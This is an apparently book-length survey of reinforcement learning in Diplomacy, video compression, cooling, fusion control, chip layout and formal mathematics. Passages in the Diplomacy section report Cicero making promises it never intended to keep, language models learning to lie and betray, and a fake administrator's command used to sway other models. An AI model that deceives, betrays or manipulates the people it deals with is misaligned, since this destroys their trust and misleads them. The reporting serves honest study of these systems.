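Suppose that everyone on one island drives on the left and everyone on another drives on the right. On either island, a driver who switches sides alone will crash, so both conventions are Nash equilibria, and they are equally safe. A driver who moves from one island to the other and keeps the old habit will crash too. The driver could avoid this by watching the traffic for a minute, but not by driving more skillfully or reasoning about cars and roads.

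When copies of a program train only with each other, chance events early in training push them towards one convention, which outsiders may not share. Each copy then does best by following that convention, and every test among the copies shows perfect results.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. If such a game has several equilibria, the two players can follow different ones without either doing worse, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff, on average, against any opponent.

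Training by regret also has weaker guarantees once players' interests overlap. In general, it guarantees only that the whole record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player would have done better by committing in advance to a single action. Suppose two copies of a program both drive on the left in half of their training rounds and both on the right in the other half. They never crash, so neither would have done better by always driving on the same side. But each copy's average strategy is to choose a side by tossing a coin, and two drivers who toss separate coins will crash half the time.

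Equilibria are also harder to compute. For a two-player zero-sum game given as a table of payoffs, linear programming finds one in time that grows moderately with the table's size. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, proved that finding an equilibrium in general games is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, even with two players. Every problem in this class has a solution that can be reached by following a path from a known starting point, but the path may be too long to follow in practice. A fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every other problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives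 every player at least a stated amount.

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack a fast method. The theorems also concern the worst possible tables, and a particular game may have a structure that makes it easy. A rough approximation may also be good enough, as it was for Pluribus in six-player poker. Finally, the theorems measure how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium, but the driver needs to find out which side of the road the islanders use, and even a complete list of equilibria would not settle that.

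### Self-play without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, tested how far self-play could go in a version of the game without messages (players call messages "press"). Even in this version, a player may control 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which often gives more than 10²⁰ combinations in a turn.

Their program, DORA, uses one network to propose a short list of actions for each player. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among these actions, using a second network, the value function, to score the positions they lead to. The results then train both networks. To find actions missing from the list, DORA takes a promising one, picks a spot on the map and randomly changes the orders of nearby units. If the altered version does better, it joins the list. Purely random orders would hardly ever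 be useful. In one example position, exactly two Austrian actions dislodge a French unit, and a random draw would find one of them about once in a million tries.

The team first tried DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, and invited top players to practise against it before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a correction to reduce the effect of chance. So better algorithms and more computation had made the huge number of options manageable.

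The results were very different with seven players. The team put one copy of a program among six copies of another and measured the single copy's share of the score, which depends on the square of the number of supply centres each player holds. If the two programs were equally strong, the single copy would average 14.3%. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

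| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA are the best evidence that conventions caused the problem. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. In Diplomacy, a support order must match the supported move exactly, so two allies who both play sensibly can still fail if one attacks where the other did not expect it.

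Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably settled on different equilibria. But the runs may not have reached equilibria at all, since in the two-player variant a program trained purely to exploit DORA beat even its most robust version 86% of the time. They may instead have learned incompatible habits, though in either case each run had learned to cooperate only with itself.

### Staying close to human play

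The remedy starts with a network that imitates people. After training on human games, it gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a. Imitation alone tends to play worse than the people it copies, so Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined it with a search for better moves. Each simulated player looks for the policy π that maximises

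u(π) − λ · Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here u(π) is the expected result, given what the others are likely to do. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policy matches human play and grows as the policy favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected result of action a, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to

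τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

An invented example has three possible actions. People usually choose A, but B and C are worth slightly more.

| Action | Human probability | Expected result | Probability with λ = 0.1 | Probability with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 0.10 | 69.5% | 2.5% |
| B | 20% | 0.15 | 29.0% | 92.9% |
| C | 1% | 0.15 | 1.5% | 4.6% |

With the lower λ, the program mostly abandons the popular but inferior action. It still chooses B about 20 times as often as C, as people do, because the two are equally good. Human data therefore has the most influence when actions have similar expected results. In those cases, self-play would settle on a convention by accident.

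Diplodocus, the program built on this idea, allows for players who differ in how closely they follow human habits. When it predicts the other players' orders, it draws λ from between 0.0001 and 0.1. It uses the lowest λ to choose its own orders, except on the opening turn. In Harsanyi's terms, each λ is a type of player, and the designers guessed which types to include. Self-play uses the same method, so the value function learns how positions turn out when play continues in a strong but recognisably human style.

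Meta tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Another program, DORA, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors of these averages are 3 or 4 percentage points, too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or to separate it clearly from a simpler program, which learned the best reply to imitated human play and averaged 23%. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to chance. Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to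 cooperate with.

Despite the penalty, Diplodocus did more than copy people. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop its successor, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it once moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which players would often regard as an act of war. He thinks Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of Diplomacy without messages.

### How Cicero negotiates

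Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game with free conversation (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The researchers had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages, 12.9 million in total.

Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. An imitation network estimates what a person would do next, given the board and Cicero's conversation with each player. Such a network can pick up misleading connections between words and actions, so Cicero corrects its estimates with the formula above, which makes an action more likely if it would benefit the player. If a player would benefit from breaking a promise, the prediction shifts towards a broken promise without the need for a separate lie detector.

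In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees and asks France to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are.

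To plan its own orders, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that fit together, because those players may have made deals in conversations it cannot see. It then chooses the orders with the best expected result for itself, with a small bonus for orders that a person would give after the same conversation. The value function used for these estimates comes from self-play without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken far too much computation. Self-play stayed close to records of human orders, which already reflect the deals people make.

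The plan then controls what Cicero writes. For each message, Cicero combines its own planned orders with orders for the recipient that are favourable to Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly accept. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the message from these two sets of orders. To train it, the team labelled the messages in human games with the orders they seemed to imply, so that the model learned which words go with which plans. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

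Finally, filters discard bad messages. In small tests, one set of filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages, and another caught 65% of messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and removes messages that would hurt Cicero, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

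Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, which left people little time to notice mistakes or discuss complicated plans.

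### Honesty and persuasion

Cicero's score does not show how much its conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three players could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero's strength was mainly tactical. But copies of a program can predict each other unusually well, and people might be more suspicious of a silent player, so messages may matter more in games with humans.

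The same team then ran 24 games between people and Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if everyone had been equally good. Before each round of talks, the people entered the orders they planned to give. The team counted a player as persuaded if they later gave an order that someone had suggested but they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

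Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as "largely honest and helpful", but a news article by Cross (2026), *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, reports that it made promises it never intended to keep. Cicero's design helps to reconcile these descriptions. Its messages about the current turn reflect the orders it plans to give, although it may later change the plan without telling anyone. Its messages about later turns are based on plans from a network that imitates people, so a promise about next year may be what a person would say in that position, without any commitment to keep it.

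Wongkamjan and colleagues mostly measured broken promises about specific moves. An automatic detector found them in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the messages it flagged contained broken promises, and it could not detect false promises of alliance, so these figures are weak evidence about honesty in general. People nevertheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,200) and about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,300). These players knew programs were taking part and became good at spotting them, which may explain part of the difference from the original league.

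### General-purpose language models

By 2025, language models could play the full game without any training for it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi-K2 when players could not send messages, but the gap almost disappeared when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

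Many models wasted turns by leaving their units where they were, and a prompt that demanded constant attack raised Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9. In a separate experiment on persuasion, lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command, which would fool few human players, worked about as often as the best of these and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much.

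Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest between 18 language models, in June 2025. It reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. Language models also attempted deception in the simulated nuclear crises of *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026). In both cases the models played only against other language models, so the results do not show whether any of them could match Cicero's performance against people.

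Other researchers have adapted language models for the game. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to play without messages. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, so it makes a series of choices among a few dozen options instead of a single choice among 10²⁰ combinations.

### Why human data was needed

Go and two-player poker each have a best way to play that does not depend on the opponent, and self-play can search for it without human players. In Diplomacy, the best order depends on what neighbouring players expect and how they will react. A thousand times more self-play would make DORA better at cooperating with copies of itself but give it no information about human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues point out, for example, that programs that invented a way to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

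This obstacle is a limit of the method. Diplodocus and Cicero overcame it with a different method, which kept self-play, value functions and search but added a model of human behaviour based on existing records. General-purpose language models also depend on human records, since they learn language and much of what they know about how people bargain from human writing.

A program might need less data if it could watch its partners for long enough. Researchers have also tried to train cooperative programs without human examples, but in 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues knew of success only in simplified settings. Their own method relied on many thousands of records of human games played on the same map under the same rules.

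## Video compression, cooling and fusion: control of engineered systems

A video encoder, a cooling plant and a fusion reactor have no aims of their own, so a program that controls one does not have to predict a rival's bluffs or win an ally's trust. But engineers often lack Go's exact rules, which the search uses, and its single clear score. In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, the DeepMind researcher David Silver said that in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

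### MuZero: planning without the rules

MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions that learn together:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a board or recent screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
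- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

The search then works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that each step down the tree uses the dynamics function instead of the rules. In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the first position in that stretch and feeds in the next five actions. At each step it compares its predictions with the reward it received, the later result and the moves the search rated highest, then adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions.

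MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, the learned model still worked well when the search had about 100 times as long per move as in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

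MuZero can learn without being given the rules, but it still needs an environment where it can easily try things out many times. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames, or 39 days of continuous play.

### YouTube: competing against past results

An AI system can practise video compression with few resources because the encoder is a program. VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely, compresses each frame partly by referring to other frames. For every frame, the encoder picks a whole number from 0 to 255 called the quantisation parameter. A higher number saves bits but loses detail. The whole video must stay within a target bitrate, so bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a car chase at the end.

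In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero to set this number while the real encoder did everything else. MuZero was trained on 20,000 clips lasting three to seven seconds. Because it was trained with the encoder it was meant to control, the researchers didn't have to rely on a simulated encoder that might be inaccurate.

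The score was harder to design. The team wanted the best picture within the bitrate limit, and measured quality by PSNR, which rises as the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels falls. A common approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for every bit over the limit, but no single penalty suits all videos and limits. The team tried a version of this approach with MuZero, but it was hard to tune and worked badly.

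The solution was to have MuZero compete against its own past results. For each video and bitrate limit, the program keeps running averages of the video quality it achieved and of how far it overshot the limit. It compares each new attempt with these averages, first on overshoot and then on quality, and scores the attempt +1 if it is better and −1 if not. The invented example below has a limit of 500 kilobits per second.

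| Average so far | New attempt | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 kbps, quality 38.0 | 505 kbps, quality 37.5 | +1 | Smaller overshoot |
| 495 kbps, quality 38.0 | 503 kbps, quality 39.0 | −1 | Over the limit |
| 495 kbps, quality 38.0 | 498 kbps, quality 38.2 | +1 | Within the limit, better quality |
| 495 kbps, quality 38.0 | 490 kbps, quality 37.8 | −1 | Within the limit, worse quality |

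The average that the program has to beat rises as the program improves. Self-play has the same effect, but this method involves only one player. However, the program must encode every video several times at each target before the average is useful, so larger collections require more training.

Mandhane and colleagues compared two versions with the encoder's standard rate control on 3,062 five-second clips. The augmented version also receives some reward for saving bits when it cannot improve the picture.

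| | Standard control | MuZero | Augmented MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Videos over the limit | 64% | 20% | 16% |

The savings are much smaller when measured by VMAF, which is designed to reflect how people perceive quality. This is to be expected, since the program was trained to raise PSNR.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) separately reports an average saving of 4% in production, on "a portion" of YouTube's live traffic. In *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022), Kahn reports the same saving but says the system handled most videos.

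Kahn also reports that in slideshows, MuZero often used too many bits on the transitions, where the picture changes most, and too few on the slides that people wanted to see. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules. They also kept the rest of the encoder, and MuZero at first controlled only the one parameter. By 2023, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev*, MuZero also helped decide how to group frames and which ones to use as references. Google DeepMind's undated page *AlphaZero and MuZero* says that MuZero makes YouTube's compression more efficient every day.

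MuZero searched ahead only during training, with 200 simulations per frame. In the tests, it used the action its policy rated highest, because searching would have taken too long. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MuZero as the only confirmed deployment in its review that plans with a learned model.

### Cooling: learning from one building

A cooling plant has an obvious score, the energy it uses, but often no good simulator. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work at two sites, a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers had no good simulator for either site, so their controller had to learn from the plants' own records. A reading every five minutes gives 288 examples a day, so one building would take about 285 years to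 produce the 30 million examples used to train AlphaGo's value function.

The existing records were also of limited use because the old controller followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged. A network trained on this data could predict energy use well from weather and demand without using the settings at all, so it couldn't help choose them. The engineers caught this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling experts expected. They also favored data from days when the new program ran the system and tried a wider range of settings.

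Every five minutes, the program generates about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several networks predict the energy each would use and its effect on 24 sensor readings that must stay within limits. If a reading must not exceed u, the program keeps a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, and α sets the degree of caution. The program usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, also allowing for disagreement, and occasionally tries something less certain in order to learn. This design keeps a value function and a search over immediate actions, but it has no self-play and no tree of future moves. The lack of a simulator was therefore a limit of AlphaGo's method that a different form of reinforcement learning got around.

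In live tests of three months each, the program and the old controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand and found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The company that ran the old controller had tuned it beforehand, so an ordinary plant might save more. But savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines ran close to capacity. The tests missed much of the summer, so savings over a full year might be lower.

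People kept a good deal of control over the program. They set 59 constraints on its actions as well as the 24 on sensor readings, and the building's safety checks could change the program's commands. If the program found no safe action, the old controller took over.

DeepMind's *Scientific advances, real world benefits* reports a saving of around 30% in the energy needed to cool Google's data centres. The economics survey does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have used only predictions. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own. This supports DeepMind's account of the method, but not the size of the saving.

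Public evidence has grown slowly since. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from working installations has not kept up with the algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a detailed simulator of a liquid-cooled supercomputer and proposes a cautious way to move a trained controller from simulation to a real data centre. Engineers would first test the controller on a small physical rig, then run it in "shadow mode" at the data centre, logging its decisions without carrying them out, before letting it control equipment there.

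### Fusion: from simulator to reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Researchers hope to produce electricity from fusion reactions in the plasma. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds and damage the machine, so a program can't learn by making millions of mistakes on a real tokamak.

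DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a simulator to train a controller for the centre's tokamak, TCV. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. To run that fast, the policy is a small network that does no search. A much larger network learns the value function but runs only in training. Designers choose the plasma's target shape, position and current, and the reward combines the errors in all three with penalties for unsafe conditions.

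The team designed the training to allow for errors in the simulator. They added the real equipment's delays, noise and voltage offsets. From one training run to the next, they varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution over ranges taken from experiments. When a run reached conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, they ended it with a penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions.

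The controller then worked on TCV without further training. In the first demonstration, the typical error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm, and the error in its current was 0.62 kiloamperes, against a goal of 5. In another experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but with far more design work. The main gain was that researchers could specify a new plasma shape without redesigning the controller. A conventional controller still created the plasma and handed it over after about 0.09 seconds.

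Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, acknowledge drawbacks that had limited the uptake of such controllers: rewards were hard to design, training was slow, and small errors could persist throughout an experiment. To reduce those errors, they gave the policy a running total of past errors, an idea from conventional control, so that even a small error would eventually lead to a response. Together with other changes, this improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation. They also cut the time needed to learn new tasks by at least two-thirds and tested the new controllers on TCV.

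*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extended the approach to DIII-D, a large American tokamak. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) and *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train controllers on existing data and ran them on the same machine. These are still experiments on research reactors, and no tokamak yet supplies electricity to a grid.

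### AlphaChip: a disputed success

Before manufacturing a chip, engineers must decide where to put its large components, called macros, and then fit many small standard cells around them. In 2021, a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a program in *Nature*, later named AlphaChip, that treats this as a game, placing one macro per move. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a simpler method then places the standard cells, and that the reward depends on the length and congestion of the wiring.

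Google claimed that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. According to the economics survey, the *Nature* paper says Google used AlphaChip for its next generation of AI chips, and DeepMind later reported its use in several generations of those chips and in other chips. People still handled the rest of the design process, including the usual checks before manufacture.

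In chip layout, the legal moves are clear and easy to simulate, but the true score is slow to compute. Engineers care about a chip's speed, power use and area, which they can measure properly only after detailed software has routed all the wires. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that this takes too long to repeat throughout training, so programs commonly minimise a rough estimate of wire length instead. They draw the smallest rectangle around each set of points that need connecting and add up half the perimeters. A layout can do well on this estimate and still have poor timing or power delivery.

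Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compared Google's public code with other methods, including simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it runs. Their first results, from 2023, suggested that simulated annealing often did better than Google's program. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected in a 2024 reply that the critics had not first trained the program on other chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had chosen outdated test cases.

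Cheng and colleagues address some of this in their revised study. They evaluate the latest AlphaChip release, both trained from scratch and fine-tuned, and add test cases with more modern technology. They also use a stronger version of simulated annealing and measure the finished layouts with commercial software. The critics still find no adequate public confirmation that AlphaChip scales to larger problems or that Google's pre-training method works as described.

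Both sides could be partly right. Google may have used AlphaChip's layouts in real chips even if another method, given the same time, would have done as well. A fair test would need Google's full training recipe and modern chip designs that everyone could inspect, but Google keeps its designs secret. Other researchers have continued to change the method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trials and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search instead, and mentions an earlier program that combined reinforcement learning with the kind of tree search used in AlphaGo.

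### Small gains and correctable errors

Across the deployments in the economics survey, most improvements measured against a working system are between a fraction of a per cent and a few per cent. Improvements measured in simulations or on historical data are often tens of per cent or more. Live gains are smaller partly because the existing systems are already good. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, for example, an effective matching program was already assigning rides when a learned estimate of where drivers would be most useful raised their income by 1.3% in a two-week test. The learning program also usually controls only a small part of the system. A gain of a few per cent can still be worth a lot at YouTube's scale.

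Fusion shows why a physical simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a controller has to move a plasma by 10 cm, but the real plasma moves 10% less than the simulated one. A fixed plan would leave it 1 cm short. A controller that measures the gap and corrects it will be 1 mm short after the second command and 0.1 mm short after the third. In AlphaGo's search, errors in the model would build up along a line of simulated moves, whereas here the controller can reduce them after each new measurement. The simulator still has to be roughly right, because if the plasma moved more than twice as far as predicted, every correction would make the error larger.

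In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) tested this kind of resilience on a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France. They trained a controller with one model of how heat moves through the plasma, then switched to two others without retraining it, and it remained robust. They also gave it false readings of the plasma's energy, and it adjusted the equipment in response, which shows that it was not just repeating memorised settings. But feedback cannot correct a faulty sensor, because the controller will bring the false reading to the target and leave the true value wrong. The controller has not yet run a real tokamak.

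Engineers can find such faults by comparing a sensor with another instrument. They can find errors in a simulator by predicting an experiment's result before running it, as Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. If the prediction is wrong, they can correct the model and try again. Equipment wears out and sensors drift, as they did in the buildings Luo and colleagues studied, so engineers have to keep making these checks and corrections.

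## Mathematics: unlimited options with a reliable checker

MuZero chose from 256 numbers for each video frame, and fixed rules determine even the 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn of Diplomacy. Negotiators and generals can take actions that are not listed in any rulebook, which some critics regard as a fundamental limit on transfer. Mathematics is a fairly clean test of this limit because a step in a proof can be any of infinitely many expressions, but there are no hidden facts, there is no opponent, and a computer can check the finished proof.

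### A proof as a series of moves

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. People usually build a Lean proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of known facts or the list of goals, which are the statements still to prove. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple theorem as an example: for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. One proof takes four moves.

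| Move | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Assumes "P and Q" and names this fact h | "Q and P" |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | Q, P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

Other proofs need a move that is much harder to find. To prove that there is always a prime number greater than n, a mathematician might enter `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`. This defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p is greater than n.

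The theorem doesn't mention n! + 1, so whoever proves it has to think of it. The command is 24 characters long. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10⁴⁸ strings of that length, nearly all of them meaningless. AlphaGo's policy network had one output for each point on the board, so it could not have represented a choice among so many strings.

### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. AlphaZero began by playing random moves, but random text is almost never a valid tactic. Hubert and colleagues therefore first trained a language model on about 300 billion words and word fragments of code and mathematics. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, so that it learned which tactics people use in which positions.

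The resulting network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. At each position, the search samples from the suggestions and runs them in Lean, which returns either the exact new position or an error. As in AlphaZero, the network's estimates direct the search towards promising lines. The search also samples more tactics at important positions, in case the first suggestions left out a good one.

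Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so AlphaProof is rewarded for finding short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. The four-move proof above scores −3 because its last two moves are on separate branches. A two-move proof, which replaces the last three moves with Lean's automatic simplifier, scores −2. A split goal works rather like an opponent's turn in Go, since the worst branch determines the position's value.

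Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but each theorem is a different starting position, so AlphaProof needed many theorems to practice on. People had written relatively few in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used another language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the Lean version stated. It chose between the two at random and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. This stage used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

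On the hardest problems, every attempt may fail, leaving AlphaProof with no successful proof to learn from. It then generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those. For example, if the problem concerns all whole numbers, a variant might concern only even ones. The variants give AlphaProof practice at a suitable level, just as self-play gives a game-playing program an evenly matched opponent.

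The table shows how AlphaProof's results improved with more computing time per problem, measured as time on a single chip. The Olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam is an undergraduate competition.

| Time per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
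| 500 days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computing time grows a thousandfold, from 12 hours to 500 days, and both success rates are still rising at the end. This suggests that the remaining difficulty was partly one of implementation. However, with practice on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

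In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. The two it failed to solve were in combinatorics. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than the contestants had. A separate program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

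Hubert and colleagues expected research mathematics to be much harder, because it requires new concepts as well as new proofs. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the field's most famous problems, but the results came mostly from a different kind of program.

### Training on checkable answers

General-purpose language models can also learn mathematics by trial and error. Hubert and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution. For a coding task, the program can run the model's code on test cases instead.

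Suppose a model tries eight times to count the primes below 100, and two attempts reach the correct answer, 25. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. A common form of training subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the correct attempts score +0.75 and the others −0.25. It then makes every word of the correct attempts slightly more likely and every word of the others slightly less likely. This is close to the REINFORCE method that AlphaGo used, and its basic form needs neither a search tree nor Lean.

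Checking only the answer can reward mistakes in training. A model that counts 1 as a prime and forgets 97 will still reach the correct count of 25 primes below 100. Checking only the answer also provides no direct way to grade a proof, because the conclusion is known from the start. Lean solves this problem by checking every step.

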